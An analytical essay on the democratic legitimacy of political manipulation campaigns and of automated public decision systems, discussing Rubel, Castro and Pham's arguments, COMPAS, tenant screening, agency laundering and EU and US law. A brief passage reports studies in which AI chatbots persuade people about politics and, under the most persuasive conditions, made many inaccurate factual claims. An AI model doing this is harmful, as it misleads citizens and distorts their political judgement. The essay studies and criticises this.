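Pham and colleagues argue that democratic decisions need collective autonomy, which a population can lack even if all its members are autonomous. They imagine an assembly in which every member is reasonable and wants to build a clinic. Rumours spread that some members will not pay their share. The rumours are false, but nobody can be sure, so each member reasonably concludes that the project will fail and votes against it. Because the members lack common knowledge of each other's good faith, the assembly rejects a project they all support. Pham and colleagues call this collective alienation and attribute it to a lack of social trust.

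A population also needs collective competence, which it gets largely through institutions. The authors give the examples of the National Institutes of Health and the Federal Reserve, which can deal with problems that voters and markets handle badly, but only if people trust them. These institutions take a long time to build. The Russian campaign spread disinformation to undermine trust in the news media. A government finds it hard to justify even a good policy to people who believe no one's account of the facts, so the authors argue that the campaign damaged normative authority as well as democratic will.

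The clinic example shows convincingly that distrust can defeat a shared aim without anyone being irrational. It fits the Russian campaign better than "Do So!". By Nix's account, the plan for "Do So!" was to get one group to stay at home, and distrust between citizens had little to do with it. Trust is also only worth protecting where people deserve it. If Trinidad's politicians were corrupt, the distrust that the movement encouraged in young people was justified.

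### Did the campaigns change anything?

Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far either organisation affected an election. Kogan said that Cambridge Analytica tried to sell "magic", and the Cruz campaign dropped psychological profiling after losing the South Carolina primary. The authors also cite psychologists who found that tailoring messages to people's personalities did influence their choices.

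The best evidence on the Russian accounts is in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of all exposure to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Trump.

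Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. They estimated that exposure changed Trump's support among these users by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a shift of 0.78 points among them would move the whole electorate by about 0.16 points. Trump's margin in Wisconsin was 0.77 points, so even the top of the range leaves little room for a decisive stochastic effect.

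The study is observational, so it cannot firmly establish cause. It covers only Twitter, so it provides little evidence about the Facebook groups aimed at Black Americans, which are central to the authors' case. It does support their account of how fragmented manipulation spreads, because most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people already followed.

Newer experiments show that online persuasion can be much stronger in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI language models. On average the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move it 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models,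 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

Giving the models personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. This counts against the idea that detailed profiles are key to political persuasion, though these profiles contained attitudes and demographic facts, not the personality traits that Cambridge Analytica advertised. Supplying many factual claims worked best. About 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 percent on average. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

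Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. When the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and a conversation takes more attention than a video of a minute or less.

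Chatbots can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a real petition with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who chatted with one about a neutral topic. The size of the effect on signing was unrelated to the size of the effect on support for the petition. A signature means less if something other than a change of mind produced it, which should worry anyone who bases legitimacy on citizens' wills.

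These results do not show that Cambridge Analytica's advertisements worked, since the firm had nothing like these chatbots. The participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a machine. Persuasion is not always a drag on legitimation, since a chatbot that openly argues for a policy and gives accurate evidence may help citizens judge it. On the authors' theory, the inaccurate claims are a greater concern than the size of the effect.

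### Can a campaign that changes few votes damage legitimacy?

Rubel and colleagues are interested in how citizens reach their decisions, so they think a campaign can do harm without changing a result. This is right in principle. In the speed-limit referendum, the haulage firm's threat of dismissal would change no votes if all its employees were going to vote no anyway, but their votes would be weaker evidence of what they freely chose.

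But the threat did reach the employees. A post that somebody scrolls past or never sees affects neither their vote nor the thinking behind it. In the last month before the 2016 election, the median Twitter user in the study by Eady and colleagues had no Russian posts in their feed. So the evidence weakens the argument about individual autonomy, even though that argument doesn't depend on who won.

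The argument about trust is harder to test. The Twitter study did not measure whether people trusted their fellow citizens or the news less after seeing the posts. Eady and colleagues also warn that a foreign campaign can succeed through the domestic reaction to it, for instance by making people doubt that an election was fair. Something like this happened in Trinidad, where officials of the People's National Movement questioned the legitimacy of the 2010 election after a 2019 documentary, *The Great Hack*, publicised "Do So!". Nix's boast was enough to cause suspicion, so much of that damage could have occurred even if the campaign had barely changed turnout.

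A campaign that changes few votes can therefore still reduce legitimacy, most plausibly by damaging trust. How much these two campaigns reduced legitimacy is unknown, and the number of people who might have seen their posts is a poor measure of it.

### Christiano on unequal information

Christiano also thinks that political manipulation is often impersonal and probabilistic, meaning that it is aimed at many people and may succeed with only a few. On this account, wrongful manipulation exploits flaws in people's reasoning that they are not responsible for. But the main wrong is to political equality, and it can be explained without appealing to an autonomous or alienated group.

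Christiano's argument begins with the fact that most people have little time for politics and have to rely on others for information. He imagines a society of employers and employees. Employers learn about law and politics at work, because their businesses depend on it, and learn more from friends in the same position. Employees and their friends do simple jobs that teach them neither. A message that informs an employer might manipulate an employee. Campaign money also comes mostly from the well-off, whose interests often differ from those of the people they are trying to persuade. As a result, one class tends to manipulate the other.

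This account explains "Do So!" at least as well as collective alienation does. A party with money secretly used young people's lack of information to reduce their political power. The account explains the Russian campaign less well, because a foreign state encouraging Americans on every side to hate each other is not one economic class taking advantage of another. The loss of trust seems more central in that case.

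Christiano's remedy is to change economic life so that more people gain political knowledge through it, while Rubel, Castro and Pham look to the platforms for a remedy.

### Should platforms improve their users' beliefs?

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) defend a limited form of epistemic paternalism in *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media*. Epistemic paternalism means acting just because one judges that it might improve what somebody knows or believes, regardless of what one thinks that person wants. It need not restrict anyone's freedom. They compare it to buying a smoke alarm for a friend who would never get round to it.

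Their main example is Click-Gap, which Facebook introduced in 2019. It compares a website's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the internet. A site that gets a disproportionate share from Facebook may be succeeding by gaming the ranking algorithm, so Facebook moves links to it lower in people's feeds. The authors argue that this supports users' autonomy, because most people want accurate beliefs and would not endorse ones they acquired through such gaming. Publishers can still post whatever they could before. The authors conclude that everyone affected could reasonably endorse the policy, and that platforms should adopt others like it.

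Click-Gap may help people in an epistemic bubble, who are missing relevant sources, but it will do little for people in an echo chamber, who have also learned to distrust those sources. The authors discuss r/incels, a misogynistic forum on Reddit whose moderators banned users who disagreed with its hate speech. Reddit closed it in 2017 for encouraging violence. They suggest that Reddit could have acted earlier by adding links from such forums to opposing views, or to places where people with different views can debate. They admit that many members would ignore the links, so they also propose limits on moderators' power to ban people. Reddit could forbid bans based on characteristics such as sex or race, and could require moderators who ban ideological opponents to state that rule openly.

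The proposal about bans would need exceptions, because it would also stop a women's support group from excluding men. These remedies also only partly address the campaigns that prompted the worry about legitimacy. Click-Gap can detect a disreputable website, but not a fake group whose posts stay on Facebook, or graffiti on a wall in Trinidad. In those cases, people mainly needed to know who was behind the message.

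The main objection is about whether the companies have the standing to do any of this. Donohue (2023), in *Click‑Gap, paternalism, and tech giants’ relationships with their users*, supports measures against misinformation but argues that paternalism, if it is ever acceptable, requires a relationship like that of a parent and child, and a company that profits from its users is not their caregiver. Donohue also thinks the definition of paternalism at issue is a bad guide for companies, because a company could avoid the charge of paternalism by not caring about its users and acting only for profit. Click-Gap probably doesn't meet the definition anyway, since Facebook is unlikely to have introduced it just to improve people's beliefs.

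The dispute about the word "paternalistic" matters little, because Rubel and colleagues agree that one should judge a policy by its effects on autonomy, freedom and well-being. Donohue's more important point is that users and society have a claim to some control over how Facebook arranges the feed, because it is so large and people depend on it so much. Rubel and colleagues test whether people could reasonably endorse a change that the company has chosen, but this doesn't give people a say in the choice. That is an awkward gap in a theory that bases legitimacy partly on citizens' own wills, especially when the change affects which political news they see.

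Donohue suggests that Facebook might owe users more control, perhaps including the right to opt out of changes to the algorithm. This would partly answer the objection, but it would also weaken the policy, because the people most likely to opt out are those who already trust the demoted sites, and the policy was supposed to improve their beliefs.

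## Requirements for accountable public use of automated decisions

In the chapter on legitimacy in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain how software can hinder citizens in judging and supporting policy, but they do not propose rules for the governments that use it. Requirements have to come from their other chapters, about how to treat people subject to automated decisions and what the users of such systems must answer for. They do not combine these into rules for public bodies, and they say that the relation between claims to information and legitimacy needs more work. The example of a city's crime forecasts later in this section combines their principles in a way that they do not.

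### The Reasonable Endorsement Test

*Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) starts from the idea that people can set their own values and can also keep to fair terms of cooperation if others do. Under its Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is permissible only if it would be allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation. They can therefore reasonably endorse a system that makes them worse off. For example, an ineffective teacher could endorse an accurate evaluation that leads to dismissal.

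For automated decisions, the authors look at four factors:

- **Reliability:** whether the system is consistently accurate.
- **Responsibility:** whether it judges people on things they control and can fairly be expected to do.
- **Stakes:** how much the decision matters. Teachers might accept an unreliable score that only they see.
- **Relative burden:** whether the system burdens some group arbitrarily, follows an unjustifiable distinction, or adds to a disadvantage the group already has.

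COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis sentencing case, is only moderately reliable. Researchers associated with its maker, Northpointe, found it accurate in about 68 percent of cases. Its questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents separated and whether a relative has been in jail, neither of which is the defendant's responsibility. In Wisconsin, the stakes are highest in sentencing. They are much lower when officials use the score to match people with drug treatment, so Rubel and his coauthors think a defendant could more plausibly endorse that use.

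The dispute about relative burden began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe replied that defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both can be true, as Rubel and colleagues show with invented figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
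|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 200 | 50 |
| Rated high risk but did not reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Rated low risk | 100 | 100 |
| Rated low risk and did not reoffend | 80 | 80 |

In both groups, 80 percent of defendants rated high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those rated low risk. But the score wrongly labels 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13 percent) as high risk, compared with 10 of the 150 White defendants (7 percent). The usual measure of false alarms counts only people who did not reoffend, and on that measure the gap is wider, at 33 percent for Black defendants and 11 percent for White defendants.

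The authors then suppose that both groups use drugs equally but the police search Black people more often. The score would predict future charges well but still add to Black people's existing disadvantage. The argument is convincing, although much of the wrong in this example lies in the policing, which no change to the software would fix.

The four factors have no weights or thresholds, so a court would know what to ask about a sentencing score but not how accurate the score has to be. A system that satisfies all four can still be impermissible, because other moral reasons can count against it.

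### What if the software is better than people?

Rubel and colleagues argue that a program is not justifiable just because it is better than the old system. There may be other options, such as a more accurate program or the same one used where less is at stake. This is one of their two replies to the point that judges are also biased and hard to audit, so a flawed program might still improve on them.

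Their other reply is that even a beneficial technology can have a moral problem worth fixing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American program that selected high-risk patients for extra care. It effectively measured need by past spending, and Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify. The program was probably better for both groups than no program, but the researchers developed a version based on health itself that worked about equally well for both.

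That example is persuasive because a better version was available. Where the only choice is between a biased judge and a somewhat less biased score, the objection keeps much of its force. The argument's own test allows for this, since it can be unreasonable to reject an arrangement if every alternative would burden other people at least as much. Legitimacy is a further question, because a score that is more accurate than judges could still leave citizens less able to understand why their courts send people to prison.

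### Does the argument need autonomy?

The philosopher Scott Hill agrees that COMPAS and the Tennessee teacher ratings are bad for the reasons the authors give, but argues that those reasons depend on neither autonomy nor the Reasonable Endorsement Test. In his view, the four factors are enough to explain what is wrong with these systems, and people with other moral theories can accept them. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can object that unreliable, high-stakes decisions turn out badly, and a virtue ethicist that a virtuous person would not make such decisions.

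Hill also offers a counterexample to the test. After a nuclear war, an AI looks after the few survivors, but will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. Hugging someone is surely still permissible, but Hill argues that nobody could reasonably endorse a principle that allows it, because they would all die if everyone endorsed that principle. The authors could reply that the danger is a reason to avoid agreeing on the principle, not an objection to it. Hill does not think the counterexample ruins their diagnoses, since a test can fail in strange cases and work well in ordinary ones.

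Hill instead proposes a convergence test, under which using an algorithm is impermissible if every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that it is. The test works well for a gym teacher whose rating depended on other people's algebra lessons, but less well for COMPAS. A consequentialist might accept a score that counts a parent's arrest against a defendant if it prevented enough crime, whereas the authors would object that the defendant is not responsible for that arrest. The theories may therefore disagree in the cases where a test would be most useful.

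Hill does not discuss the legitimacy argument, and the critique applies only partly to it, and best to the argument about PredPol. Without mentioning autonomy, one can say that evidence about burglary does not justify helicopter patrols and that this leaves citizens with poorly supported beliefs. A consequentialist could also want well-informed citizens because they are more likely to notice bad policies.

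Autonomy is harder to remove from the argument about democratic will. If someone voted a certain way because of a threat or a fake group, Rubel and colleagues think the vote carries less authority, even if the outcome was good. A consequentialist can say that such interference is generally harmful, but that does not explain why this particular vote counts for less. Christiano's appeal to political equality is a stronger alternative than the consequentialist one.

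The AI counterexample is also weaker against legitimacy, even though the paper describes the will-based criteria of Rawls and Pettit as versions of reasonable endorsement, which might suggest that they fail in the same way. Saying that no government could be legitimate in Hill's world is much less strange than saying that hugging would be wrong there.

### Claims to information and correction

A decision can wrong a person through its secrecy as well as its result. Rubel and colleagues distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of one's life and decide what to think about them.

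Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job opportunity at the Red Cross because a background check listed a drug charge against a different Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. The screening company, ChoicePoint, had her address and Social Security number, but its instant search did not use them. ChoicePoint refused to correct the error, saying it could not alter its sources. She then found at least ten other companies with false reports about her. One company had added charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

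The principle of informed practical agency gives someone in Taylor's position a claim to information about a decision system under four conditions:

1. The information would help the person to act on their plans and values.
2. It would help because the system has restricted their ability to do so.
3. The system's effects bear heavily on significant parts of their life.
4. The information would let them correct or reduce those effects.

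The claim is stronger if the system is supposed to assess things the person is responsible for and if it makes errors. Both were true for Taylor. If she had known that the companies confused people with similar names, she could have warned employers or supplied a better report.

Information alone would not have made ChoicePoint fix its records, so the authors add a principle of informational control. People have a claim to correct false information about themselves if the system has restricted their practical agency, the effects on their lives are serious, and a correction would help. The claim is stronger if the system purports to judge what they are responsible for.

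Carmen Arroyo's case shows why a claim to information cannot depend only on its usefulness. Her son Mikhail could not walk, speak or care for himself after an accident in 2015, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. The building's manager used CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening program, which reported a disqualifying criminal record without describing it. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager refused to let him move in, and by the time Arroyo learned the reason, it was too late for the information to be useful.

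The principle of informed cognitive agency has only one condition, that the system affects a significant part of the person's life. Even when nothing can change the outcome, the person has a claim to understand it. Rubel and his coauthors compare withholding this information to a kind lie, which can wrong somebody without changing anything they do. Arroyo needed to know that an automated check had produced the result and had ignored her son's condition, but she did not need the program's code.

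All these claims to information are defeasible, meaning that stronger considerations can outweigh them. This is part of how Rubel and his coauthors answer the objection that algorithms affect so much of life that people could demand information about almost anything. They say that music recommendations and suggested driving routes do not restrict practical agency, and that insurance and airline prices are borderline cases. A claim can hold even if most people will never use the information, just as doctors have to explain the treatments they propose even though most patients accept them. The cost of providing information counts against a claim, especially when little is at stake.

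### What democratic agency adds

People can also have a claim to know about systems that barely affect them. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record, whether or not the person had one. Rubel and colleagues argue that a White user, who may have little personal stake in this, still has a claim to know about it, because citizens need to understand how powerful institutions affect people's basic rights. They base this claim on democratic agency, the access to information that legitimation requires.

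This means a public body must do more than answer complaints from affected people. A resident who has never been stopped can still ask how the police choose where to patrol, because the police act in that resident's name too.

The objection about breadth is harder to answer here because the limits on practical agency do not apply and almost any policy matters to legitimation in some way. Rubel and his coauthors acknowledge that they have not settled how much information citizens need. Their view that people's responsibilities vary with expertise and community suggests a partial answer, which is that a city should publish enough for interested residents, journalists and researchers to judge a policy, in a form that others can follow, but need not make sure that everyone reads it.

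### Agency laundering

Disclosure is of limited use if officials then say that the software made the decision. Rubel and colleagues introduce the idea of agency laundering with a university example. A department chair wants to abolish a subject and appoints a committee whose members are certain to abolish it. When colleagues complain, the chair says that it was the committee's decision. Someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

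1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They give another person, group, process or technology a causal role in it.
3. They present its contribution as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. This obscures their own causal role.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what they are responsible for.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If a chair is committed to democratic government and for that reason lets a committee decide, the chair has to explain only the delegation, even if the result was predictable.

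Rubel and his coauthors think Houston's school district laundered its agency. The district defended its teacher ratings as reliable measures of pupils' progress, but that is not the same as a teacher's contribution to that progress. Teachers lost their jobs for being ineffective, though the scores could not show that they were. Because the public has a stake in how a school district treats its teachers, this also obstructed citizens. That is a further reason to doubt their claim that the ratings do not obviously hinder legitimation.

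Rubel and his coauthors think the courts in the Loomis case avoided agency laundering. The sentencing judge gave reasons besides the COMPAS score, and Wisconsin's supreme court required judges to support any use of COMPAS with independent factors. But Rubel and his coauthors admit that the judge could have chosen the sentence because of the score and found the other reasons afterwards. Written reasons are therefore weak evidence that a judge decided independently of the score. Asking judges to record a provisional view before they see a score would be a better check.

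This implies, although the authors do not state it as a rule, that officials who use software have a duty to be ready to give their own reasons for adopting it and for the decisions they make with it. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically satisfy this duty, because a reviewer with too little time or training can become someone to blame. The authors leave open whether laundering has to be intentional. For public bodies, intent should probably not matter much, since the person who lost a job gets no proper explanation either way.

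### What a city would have to do

Suppose a city wants to use software that forecasts burglaries to direct police patrols. Before the council votes, the city would have to publish what data the software uses, what officers may do in the forecast areas, and the evidence for each tactic separately. If it has evidence about patrols but none about helicopters or street stops, it should say so. If the police later wanted to use helicopters, they would have to present evidence about them first. Once the software was in use, the city would publish the number of stops and crimes in each neighbourhood so that residents could judge the relative burden.

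Each day's forecasts could stay secret for a time, because burglars might use them. The authors suggest that when people cannot see how a system reached its conclusions, a surrogate should be able to check for them. An independent auditor could do this for the city.

The city would also need a way to correct its data. In the earlier illustration of the PredPol model, one burglary raised a square's expected rate from 0.01 crimes a day to 0.03. If a clerk entered that burglary three times, the rate would rise to 0.07 and could lead to unnecessary patrols. If officers kept stopping a resident there, that resident would have a strong claim to a correction. The city could not use Houston's excuse that changing one record meant paying to recalculate everything, because the software recalculates every morning.

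Finally, the police chief would have to explain the patrols, and officers would have to give their own reasons for each stop. Residents are not responsible for burglaries that other people committed on their street, so being inside a forecast area should not count against them. The city should refuse any contract whose secrecy terms prevent these explanations. Meeting these requirements would make it easier for citizens to judge whether the policy is legitimate, but would not prove that it is.

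### How the claims compare with the law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to Rubel and colleagues' claims. It gives people rights to see their personal data and correct errors in it. Article 22 also gives them, with some exceptions, a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Rubel and colleagues defend all of these rights and a right to explanation, though whether the regulation included one was disputed when they wrote.

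The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of that dispute. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the authors recommend for Arroyo. If a company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the interests. The ruling is broader than the authors' principles in one respect, because it covers a €10 phone contract, which is not a significant part of most people's lives.

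The words "based solely" could have let companies avoid the rule by having a person approve each result. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding on a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). That reasoning would probably cover a manager who simply adopted CrimSAFE's result, but it is less clear whether it would cover a judge who weighed a score with other evidence.

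Article 22 may change. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the European Commission proposed to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped that change.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online compliance guide. It would therefore suit a case like Loomis better, but it may have little effect before 2 December 2027. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. However, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main obligations for many high-risk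 systems, including those in education and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Article 86 was not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were postponed.

American law gave Taylor and Arroyo less help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires background-check companies either to notify people or to keep strict procedures for accuracy, and some companies deny that it applies to them. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test their high-impact AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and could grant waivers.

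The memorandum also required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. These inventories serve democratic agency more directly than the European rights to explanation. Those rights belong to people affected by particular decisions, so they would do little for a resident who wants to judge a crime map. The memorandum would not help that resident either, because it binds federal agencies, not city police departments, school districts or state courts.
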